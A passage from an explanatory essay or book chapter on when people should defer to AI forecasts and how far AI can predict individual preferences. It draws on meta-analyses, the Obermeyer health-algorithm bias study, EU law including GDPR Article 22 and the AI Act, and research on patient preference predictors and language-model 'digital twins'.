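Many people propose letting AI advise and a person decide, in the hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how well such combinations perform. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. Those papers reported 370 results from 106 experiments.

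To compare results from very different tasks, they converted each one to *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

(The full version includes a slight correction for small samples.) If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.5 means the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. In the table below, a positive figure means the combination did better than the alternative. The last column comes from a 2026 update by the same researchers.

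| What the human-AI combination faced | *g*, 2024 | *g*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) | |
| The same, where AI alone was the stronger | −0.54 | |
| The same, where people alone were the stronger | +0.46 | |

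So AI advice helped people on average, but the pair did worse than the better partner would have done alone. In one of the experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone scored 73%. They would have gained four points by accepting every suggestion. In the same experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice from the AI, which also scored 73% on this task. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when the AI is wrong only if they are good at the task themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

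This is a strong argument for deference on checkable questions where the machine is better, but it has considerable limits. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly used classification software. It still concludes that where an AI is already better at scorable decisions, human input has repeatedly made results worse unless the collaboration was carefully designed.

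Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the older evidence in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for, read and code experiments on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 420 papers. Only 171 of its 1,955 results compare people working with AI against whichever of the two does better alone, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Those results show the same pattern as before, with a shortfall that is, if anything, a little larger. The agents may have misread papers, though, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage themselves.

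One of their exploratory findings is more encouraging, since pairs of people and AI did better when they divided a task than when they didn't. Other features of those experiments may explain the difference, but it is consistent with the idea of having the AI make the forecast and the person weigh the values. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 set had tried a fixed division of that kind, which is too few to support a conclusion.

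Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the poor average result is partly due to how researchers run the experiments. They went back to the 74 papers and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one sitting without feedback, and so had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When participants got explanations without feedback, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the combination tended to do better (*g* = +0.30), although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to +0.48. No experiment had deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies could explain the difference.

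Their result is a problem for personal decisions, which offer almost no feedback of this kind. Ana will decide about the job only once, and she will never see how the other choice would have gone. She can't learn by repetition when to overrule the machine, which is one more reason to rely on forecasts that someone else has tested.

But these experiments can't show that she should also defer about what matters to her. Researchers need a standard for scoring each task, and whether a hotel review is fake doesn't depend on what the participant cares about. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the stronger partner alone would have been the better choice only on the measures studied. The case for deference therefore covers *P*, the probabilities in the expected-value formula, but not *V*, the values.

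### How a value judgment gets into a forecast

Forecasts can contain value judgments, which makes the split harder to apply, as a well-known case from American health care shows. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The software gave each patient a risk score, and at the hospital studied, patients in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme.

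The score forecast what a patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for need. Sick people cost more, and hospitals have tidy records of cost, but this measure understated the needs of Black patients. They cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same amount of chronic illness, in part because they had more trouble getting care. The software therefore ranked them as healthier than they were. Among patients at the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients the same priority would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

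The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so comparing its scores with the following year's bills would have revealed little wrong. The value judgment lay in the choice of what to predict, because using cost to hand out help means judging patients' need by how much the health system already spends on them. Probably nobody would have defended that if asked. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

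Values also enter when somebody turns a probability into a label. Suppose a hospital's software warns nurses that a patient may fall. A warning makes sense when the expected harm of staying silent is greater than the expected harm of a false alarm, or

$$p \times L_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times L_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}$$

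where *p* is the chance of a fall and each *L* is the harm done by that kind of mistake. If the software warns at 10%, whoever chose that setting has in effect decided that a missed fall is nine times as bad as a needless visit to the bedside. At 25% it is three times as bad. The nurse sees only "high risk" and has no way of knowing which. The philosopher Christine Susienka makes a similar point about lending: in Susienka (2026), *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a bank may set its software to avoid risky borrowers even though this also shuts out some safe ones, and the aim is then no longer to assess risk accurately.

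A person who receives a forecast can therefore ask exactly what the system predicted, which records it used, and how somebody turned the number into words. Ana's case could involve the same kind of problem as the health algorithm. A forecast about older men based on records of paid home care would count a man as independent even if his daughter did everything for him. Ana's father is in roughly that position now, and he would lose her help if she moved.

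### Ana's break-even point

Suppose that Ana finds a forecast she trusts, and that she is willing to put rough numbers on the outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 100, staying is worth 65 to her. Moving is worth 90 if her father stays well. If he comes to need daily help while she is far away, it is worth some lower figure, *x*, which she finds very hard to name. With *p* as the chance that he will need that help,

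$$EV(\text{move}) = (1-p) \times 90 + p \times x$$

and moving wins if this exceeds 65. At a 40% risk, the good outcome contributes 0.6 × 90 = 54, so 0.4*x* has to supply more than the missing 11, and moving wins only if *x* is above 27.5. At a 30% risk, the good outcome contributes 63. Only 2 points are missing, and any *x* above about 6.7 will do.

Ana thinks about phone calls from the hospital and weekends on the train, and decides that she could accept any value of *x* from 20 to 35. She may be unsure of her own feelings, or, if the options are on a par, there may be no exact figure to find. At a 40% risk, an *x* of 20 makes moving worth 62, so she should stay, and an *x* of 35 makes it worth 68, so she should go. The choice then depends on her values, and a more careful chatbot can't make it for her. At a 30% risk, moving is better for every *x* in her range, so she can decide from the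 forecast without settling on an exact figure.

The break-even value for any risk is

$$x^{*} = 90 - \frac{25}{p}$$

which falls inside her range when *p* is between about 36% and 45%. Below that she should move, and above it she should stay, whichever figure in her range she prefers. So the calculation tells her what a better forecast would be worth. If the published figures put the risk somewhere between 30% and 40%, an assessment by her father's doctor could end the argument. If they put it at 40% and the doctor agrees, she has learned what she can from forecasts.

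The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, but a chatbot can do it for her. It can help most if she asks for the break-even value ("How bad would it have to be before staying was better?"), because she can then decide on *x* herself. The answer to "Should I go?" would depend on an *x* that might not be hers.

The decimals overstate how precise the result is. The 65 and the 90 are her values too, and the model fixes the value of staying at 65 whatever the risk. If a lower risk of decline would also make staying more pleasant, the 65 should be higher. At 70, with a 30% risk, moving would be better only if *x* were above 23.3, which is back inside her range. The calculation also leaves out what the move would mean to her father, except to the extent that her own numbers include it.

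### When professionals decide about other people

Decisions by a doctor, judge or loan officer also involve both a forecast and a weighing of values, but the values at stake mostly belong to somebody else. It therefore matters more whether the software flags that a decision needs attention or recommends what to do.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, of INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, compared two kinds of AI help in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. In some games an AI showed the best move at certain critical moments, in others it only flagged that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help. Showing players the best move improved that move most, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Flagging the moment led to a smaller immediate improvement but better play afterwards.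 Over the whole game, both kinds of help were better than none.

Experienced players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from a flag alone, whereas weaker players often needed to be told the move. The researchers also note that a pilot about to hit another aircraft needs an instruction because there is no time to reflect. Chess is a clean test because a strong program can rank the moves in any position, but it can't show a further reason to prefer flags in medicine. If a doctor and patient are told only that the patient's kidneys are failing, they can still weigh a longer life against months of dialysis, whereas a recommendation to start dialysis already includes a judgment about that tradeoff.

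Flags also have drawbacks. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, observe that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that resolving a contradiction takes time. Radiologists have abandoned some accurate tools for this reason. Wolczynski and colleagues propose software that learns where a particular expert goes wrong and stays silent when its advice is unlikely to be worth the interruption. By this reasoning, a less accurate system can be the better adviser if it is good at the cases the expert finds difficult. They tested the idea with real data and simulated behaviour, not with doctors at work. Setting up such software still requires a value judgment, because somebody has to decide how much a doctor's time is worth compared with a missed tumour.

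Susienka's main argument is that some decisions should stay with a person even if the machine always gets them right. It goes roughly like this:

1. People are entitled to *recognition respect*, the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent.
2. When a doctor or judge makes a life-changing decision about someone, that respect requires a person to endorse the judgment as their own, aware of what it means for that life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight".
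3. An AI system can't do this, because it has no self-awareness and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. So a patient or defendant whose case a machine decides has lost something, whether or not the decision was correct.

She adds that professionals who stop making hard judgments become less able to make them and feel less responsible for how their society treats people. She doubts that having a person sign off solves the problem, because someone under pressure to keep up will seldom overrule the software.

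The argument explains why many people would object to receiving a life sentence from a machine even if it never made mistakes. It is less clear how much the loss of recognition should count. If the gap in the emergency study held up in practice, a hospital that insisted on unaided human diagnosis at triage would misdirect some patients for the sake of respect, and most of them would presumably rather get well. Human decisions don't reliably provide recognition either. A benefits office, for example, may take months to reply and then send a form letter. Susienka also goes too far when she says that probabilities give no information about an individual case, because a doctor who thinks a patient will probably recover is also drawing on what happened to other patients.

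She accepts that a defendant might prefer a machine if his country's courts have long treated people like him unfairly, and she wouldn't stop him. She also accepts that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option if the alternative is a long delay. She leaves it to public debate to settle which decisions deserve protection. Much of her objection disappears if the machine supplies only the forecast. A doctor who reads "60% chance of surviving the operation", sits down with the patient and takes responsibility for what they decide together is bearing the weight in her sense. Her objection still applies to a doctor who reads out the machine's recommendation.

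### What European law requires

European law already draws a similar line. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously, as a refused loan does. The right does not apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision.

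A rule against decisions based "solely" on automated processing seems easy to avoid. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and sells them to lenders. After a lender turned down an applicant because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to reveal the weights, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied a forecast and that the lender had made the decision.

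The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's decision counted, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law, because the lender would have to explain a decision without knowing how the score was produced, while the agency that did know would have no duty to the applicant.

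Whether a number counts as a forecast or a decision therefore depends on how people use it. The ruling doesn't set an exact limit on how much they can rely on it. If a loan officer considers the score alongside an applicant's new job and history of paying rent, the score probably counts as a forecast, but if the officer clicks "refuse" whenever the score is red, it probably counts as a decision, however the bank describes it in its procedures.

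Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used for credit scoring, emergency triage and filtering job applications. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule or disregard it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

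This duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

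The evidence on human-AI combinations is in tension with this duty. When a machine is better than its overseer at a task whose results can be checked, an overseer who overrules it may make the results worse, as the people judging hotel reviews did. And an overseer who compared each American health score with the patient's later bills would have approved the scores. The duty makes more sense if overseers spend less time second-guessing individual forecasts and more time examining whether the system predicts the right thing, where its cut-offs lie, and which cases involve an unusual fact that the system doesn't account for.

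These rules apply to organisations that make decisions about people. They do little for someone who asks a chatbot about their own life, because legally that person makes the decision, however much they rely on the answer. If Ana typed "Should I take it?" and followed the answer, she would have no right to a human review of the advice.

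## Checking how well a machine can predict what a person wants

Ana's choice depended on *x*, the value to her of living far away if her father came to need daily help, and she found *x* very hard to estimate. A chatbot that had read ten years of her emails might offer to estimate it for her. *Preference prediction* means using data about a person, or about similar people, to infer what that person would choose. If machines did this reliably, people could check at least some of the values behind a machine's advice, and the argument against relying on that advice would be weaker.

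One method works from past choices. If a man has picked the cheaper of two flights nine times in ten, software predicts that he will do so again. This assumes that he chose what he valued, that he still values it, and that the new decision resembles the old ones. (It also can't detect options that were on a par for him, because he had to pick one anyway.)

Another method predicts what a person wants from the preferences of similar people. Researchers ask thousands of people what they would want in some situation, record characteristics such as age and religion, and build a formula that predicts the answer of someone who never took the survey. The formula works only if those characteristics correlate with the preference and the person is fairly typical of those who share them.

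In the newest method, a language model is given the person's own words, such as emails or an interview transcript, and predicts how that person would answer a question. This works only if the text contains evidence about the decision and the model uses it instead of falling back on what most people would say. Ana's emails to her employer, for example, may show how punctual she is without showing how she would feel on a ventilator.

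These methods have mainly been tested on medical decisions for patients who cannot speak. If a stroke left Ana's father unconscious, someone would have to decide for him whether doctors should try to restart his heart if it stopped. That person, usually a relative, is called a *surrogate*. Under the usual ethical standard, *substituted judgment*, the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. So there is something definite to predict, which is not true of most personal decisions.

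### How often relatives guess right

Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate guessed correctly, so researchers use hypothetical cases. They ask people who can still speak what they would want in, say, a coma after a major stroke, and separately ask each person's surrogate to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their own 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed by default, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve predictions. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

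Agreement varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of dementia studies, reports agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. One of the older studies in the review linked prior discussion with better predictions, contrary to other evidence that discussion doesn't help.

Many surrogates don't realise how often they are wrong. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with their partners' answers. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well, yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. People who felt they knew their partner's wishes were right somewhat more often.

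Surrogates may make some of these errors even when they know what the patient wants. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own. For example, a wife may say that her husband would want everything tried partly because she isn't ready to lose him.

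Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule against the surrogates. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where Shalowitz and colleagues could compare the two, it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (They think these scenarios were easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates beat their usual 68%.)

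Predicting the most common answer for everyone works well whenever most people want the same thing, so relatives who do no better than this rule do not necessarily know very little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, after a stroke. Their surrogates predicted the answers with 96% accuracy, but 195 of the 200 wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

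Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from shuffling the surrogates' answers among the patients at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than shuffling. In the stroke study *p*ₒ was 0.96 and *p*ₑ was about 0.951, so kappa was only 0.18.

### The patients a good average leaves out

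A predictor can have respectable overall accuracy and still misjudge most of the people who would refuse a treatment. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 out of 100 unconscious patients would accept a treatment and 20 would refuse it. Always guessing "accept" would be right 80 times. A predictor that misjudges 12 of the refusers and 4 of the accepters would be right 84 times.

| Method | Right guesses | Refusers treated anyway | Accepters left untreated |
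|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "accept" | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The predictor | 84 | 12 | 4 |

The predictor is more accurate, but doctors who follow it would still override the wishes of 12 of the 20 people who would have refused. It is wrong most often about people who differ from the majority, and knowing the individual's wishes matters most for them.

The more accurate method may not be an improvement. Compared with always guessing "accept", it spares 8 people a treatment they didn't want but denies 4 people one they wanted. If going without a wanted treatment is more than twice as bad as receiving an unwanted one, always guessing "accept" does less harm. Someone has to judge how bad each error is before choosing a method, and the answer could reasonably differ between antibiotics and months on a ventilator.

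Doctors could also use the predictor without automatically following its predictions. It labels 12 patients as refusers and is right about 8 of them, so the label would be a good reason to call the family or look again for a written directive. Similar flags helped experienced chess players, who then found the move themselves.

### Predictors built for patients

The idea of a *patient preference predictor* goes back to the crude rule of 2007, but Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys that asked people what they would choose in various medical situations and recorded their age, gender, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate how likely an unconscious patient was to want a treatment.

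In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues described the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict who would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used what a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, and the most accurate was right 70.6% of the time.

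The 667 people in Meier's study came from the same survey programme, and 63.3% of them wanted CPR. If the split was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model's 70.6% would be an improvement of about seven percentage points. That is a real gain, and the comparison with partners is fair, but the gain is much smaller than the model's 20.6-point lead over a coin toss. On another of Meier's questions, always predicting the majority answer would have been more accurate than the partners were. Some 94.6% of people would forgo life-prolonging measures when there was little hope of recovery, but only 81.3% of partners predicted the answer correctly.

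In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a predictor tailored to the individual patient. Their opening case is a married 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey could show what most young women would want. Earp and colleagues would instead *fine-tune* a language model, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialized set of text, in this case text by or about her. It might include her emails, social media posts, health records, answers to medical questionnaires, and choices between competing benefits in an app, and relatives could add what they knew.

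The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question. It would also estimate how sure the patient was and how she would have wanted the decision made, including how much say to give her husband.

Nobody has yet shown that personalised patient preference prediction works. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, that they haven't completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They base their optimism partly on the Swiss models, which weren't language models, and partly on a study of simulated interviewees outside medicine.

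Some studies have tested whether language models can predict patients' medical choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed GPT-4 a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost, then asked it to predict the same patient's further choices. It was right 53% of the time after five examples, barely better than chance, and about 70% of the time after 28. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a 2026 conference abstract on kidney transplants, the same group reports 75.5% accuracy after one earlier choice and 80.0% after five.

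Both studies used synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from statistical patterns in real patients' responses. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can pick up such patterns, but a sick person who changes their mind after a bad night is harder to predict.

The choice of comparison can also make a model look better than it is. A related conference poster, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), concludes that language models beat caregivers, but it takes caregivers' typical accuracy to be 50%. A model would need to be considerably more accurate to beat the 68% in the 2006 review. The fairest test would have surrogates and the model answer the same questions about the same patients.

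### Training an agent to speak for its user

One experiment showed a language model's recommendations to real people. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) studied *advance care planning*, in which people record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. The 15 participants, recruited in Singapore, were all over 40 and had some experience of serious illness, their own or that of someone close to them. Six of them could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

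Each participant first told the GPT-4o-based agent which daily activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives who disagree. In each scenario, the participant chose for or against CPR and gave reasons. The agent showed its recommendation and reasoning only after that, and the participant said whether they agreed and what it had missed. Their comments became input for the next round.

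Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in 9 of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind. So the agent's recommendations matched people's original choices in only 56 of 75 cases (74.7%). Guessing the majority answer to each scenario, with no other information about the participants, would have matched 53.

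Agreement and prediction are therefore different measures. The nine changes of mind may have happened because the agent's reasons reminded people of things they cared about, and so helped them think, or because a fluent explanation swayed people who had no settled view. The study couldn't distinguish between these possibilities, though Sim and colleagues take the changes as a sign that influence ran both ways. With 15 participants, the study also couldn't establish how accurate such an agent would be in general.

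The study was designed to find out what role people would want an agent to have. Some wanted a tool to help them work out their own values or rehearse hard situations. Others imagined an agent that would defend their recorded wishes against quarrelling relatives, or one that would make decisions for a person to approve. The researchers favour an advocate that learns someone's preferences over years and speaks up for them in discussions about their care.

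### Copies of individuals

Much of the optimism about personal prediction comes from outside medicine. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that their predictor is feasible.

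The comparison with people's own repeated answers is sensible, because a model shouldn't be expected to reproduce a person's answers more consistently than the person does. But it leaves out the baseline used in the stroke study, the score from giving the typical answer every time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) made that comparison on four public datasets, though Park's was not among them. Predicting that everyone would give the average human answer to each question was more accurate than the language model on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

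Twin-2K-500 is a survey of 2,058 people who answered more than 500 questions. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that language-model copies of these people were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the human ceiling, but guessing the average answer would have scored higher.

To find out what the copies were missing, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{average answer} + \text{person signal} + \text{person-by-item signal} + \text{noise}$$

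Suppose people rate the importance of living near their parents at 60 out of 100 on average, and Ana rates it at 85, a gap of 25 points. If she rates most things 5 points higher than other people do, 5 points of that gap are *person signal*. Of the other 20 points, the part that would reappear if she answered again next month is *person-by-item signal*, which reflects how she feels about this particular question, and the rest is *noise*.

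The Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could estimate the size of each part. Noise made up 38.8% of the variation around the average answer, person signal 6.4%, and person-by-item signal 54.8%. The copies recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it.

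People have stable views that set them apart from others, and asking them is a much better way to discover those views than simulating their answers. More information about each person improved the simulation, but only to a limited extent. In a related set of studies, the model explained 0.10% of the variation around the average when it knew nothing about the person, 2.19% with demographic details, and 4.44% with the full record of their earlier answers. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Newer models may improve on this, but the differences between those tested give little reason to expect a large improvement.

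An ordinary statistical formula trained on the same records explained 9.00%. Ahn and colleagues point out that the formula had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. A predictor like Rid and Wendler's would also have that advantage, because its designers would survey people about the treatments at issue. For now, such a predictor seems more promising than a simulated patient.

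Fine-tuning, which Earp and colleagues rely on, made predictions worse in both cases that Ahn and colleagues examined. The models' answers became more varied, as real people's are, but they matched each person's own answers less often. But those models learned from many people's answers, so this wasn't a direct test of a model trained on one patient's emails.

The copies recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about which policies participants would support, but under 1% on 29 other questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether the profiles lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. Either way, a copy's good score on political questions is weak evidence that it would answer a question about tube feeding well.

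Longer conversations may not solve this. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), subtitled "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies", cites an experiment in which interviews that adapted to each person's answers produced no better copies than fixed questionnaires did. It also cites a study in which a language model asked people about their preferences but did not become significantly more accurate on moral matters. A person can talk for an hour about being cautious and devoted to her family without revealing whether she would take the job.

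An AI imitation of a person can be very convincing, at least to strangers. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers judged replies written by a real person or by language models imitating that person, and they picked some of the imitations at least as often as the real replies. Seven people who knew the person picked the real replies most often. The groups were tiny, but the result is a reason not to trust a digital twin just because it sounds natural.

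### Popular choices and narrow ones

A model that leans towards typical answers might also make typical choices when it acts for someone. In a Columbia Business School study, *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 110,000 real choices by 1,000 American Facebook users. They took 100 pages that each user followed, such as those of singers or television programmes, and sorted them into pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o chose which page the user should follow. It chose both as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, with the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates.

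The users followed both pages in every pair, so neither agent could pick something they had shown no interest in. The researchers compared the agents' picks with a random pick from each pair. Both agents picked slightly more popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations against 0.21 for the generic agent. An agent told that a woman likes country music can keep choosing it, even though she also follows a chess champion.

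In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents based on a newer model also chose for them. This time the generic agent's picks were far more popular than people's own, by 2.2 standard deviations. The personalised agent, which worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, chose less popular titles than the people did, but its selections were slightly less varied on one of two measures. With most versions of this agent, people with unusual tastes were no more likely to receive unusual picks. The exception was a version that had seen the person's earlier choices in the same category, which fits the finding that copies do best when they have information directly relevant to the question.

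The Facebook data are from 2007 to 2012. Matz and colleagues measured popularity and variety, not whether people would have been happy with the results, and plenty of people want a popular film. The study doesn't show that an agent would push someone towards conventional choices about their career or how they die, but it gives a reason to check whether one would.

### Whether a correct prediction would be enough

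Relatives who decide for a patient are often wrong about what the patient wants, and many suffer anxiety and distress from feeling solely responsible for whether someone lives. Earp and colleagues argue that even a prediction tool no more accurate than these surrogates could help by giving a quick answer when there is nobody to ask, or by sharing the burden when there is. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people with experience as surrogates supported the idea, although they wanted to decide how doctors would use the prediction.

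A common objection is that predicting a patient would agree to an operation isn't the same as getting their consent. This objection has limited force when the patient is unconscious, because a relative's answer isn't the patient's consent either. Both the prediction and the relative's answer are guesses about what the patient would want, and it is hard to see why doctors should follow the less accurate one.

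Critics also make a narrower version of the objection. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a predictor based on demographics threatens autonomy because decisions about a patient should reflect that patient's own values rather than facts about people of the same age or race. Such a predictor might correctly forecast that a devout man of 80 would refuse a ventilator without anyone having weighed his reasons. Earp's personalised version is meant to answer this objection, and could even point to an email in which the man described a friend's illness. Patients may also care who decides. A father might want his daughter to choose even if software would guess his wishes more accurately, and Earp and colleagues would have the predictor account for that preference too.

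Predictions based on groups also raise a worry about fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, and that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained mostly on white patients could wrongly predict that a Black patient would refuse CPR. A model that used race might be more accurate on average but still be wrong about that patient, and the mistake could be fatal. Some surrogates in the interview study feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

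People also change their minds. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that most patients' wishes about the end of life were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. In the Singapore study, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference within one session. A model built from emails a man wrote at 60 might predict perfectly what he wanted then, but nobody could be sure he still wanted it at 79. Relatives' knowledge can also be out of date, although one who visited last week may have heard something new.

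Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that deals with several of these objections. While a patient can still decide, the software could draft an advance directive from what it knows, and the patient could correct and approve it. The document would state what the patient wants, and a wrong prediction would take only a few minutes to correct. Ana's father could do this now. If the draft said he would refuse CPR and he crossed that out, Ana would learn that he doesn't want to refuse it, which she had not learned from the software's prediction or her own guess.

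The same reasoning counts against predicting Ana's own preference about the job. Doctors predict a patient's wishes because they cannot ask the patient, but a chatbot can ask Ana. Its guess about *x* might help her notice what she thinks, especially if she disagrees with it, but it should not replace her answer.

### What to ask of an accuracy figure

If a company advertises an assistant that is "85% accurate at knowing what you would choose", a buyer should first ask how simpler methods would have scored on the same questions. One such method is to give the most common answer every time. Another, if the assistant would replace a relative, is to ask the relative. The person's own consistency sets the upper limit, so if people repeat their answers only 90% of the time, a score of 85% is close to the best possible.

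It also matters how often the assistant was right about people who differed from the majority and which of its mistakes would do more harm, but a single overall score doesn't show either. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) sets a good example by scoring simulated survey respondents on six separate measures, including how well they match each person and whether they do equally well for different demographic groups.

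The remaining questions concern how the company ran the test. Real people should have given their answers before they saw the prediction, and the questions should resemble the decision the buyer has in mind. Accurate predictions about films don't show that an assistant can predict whether someone would want to leave an ageing parent. To test that, researchers would need many people who had faced the same choice and recorded beforehand what they wanted. Even then, a correct prediction would show only what each person chose, which may not have been best for them or for the parent.

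## Accounting for the other people the decision affects

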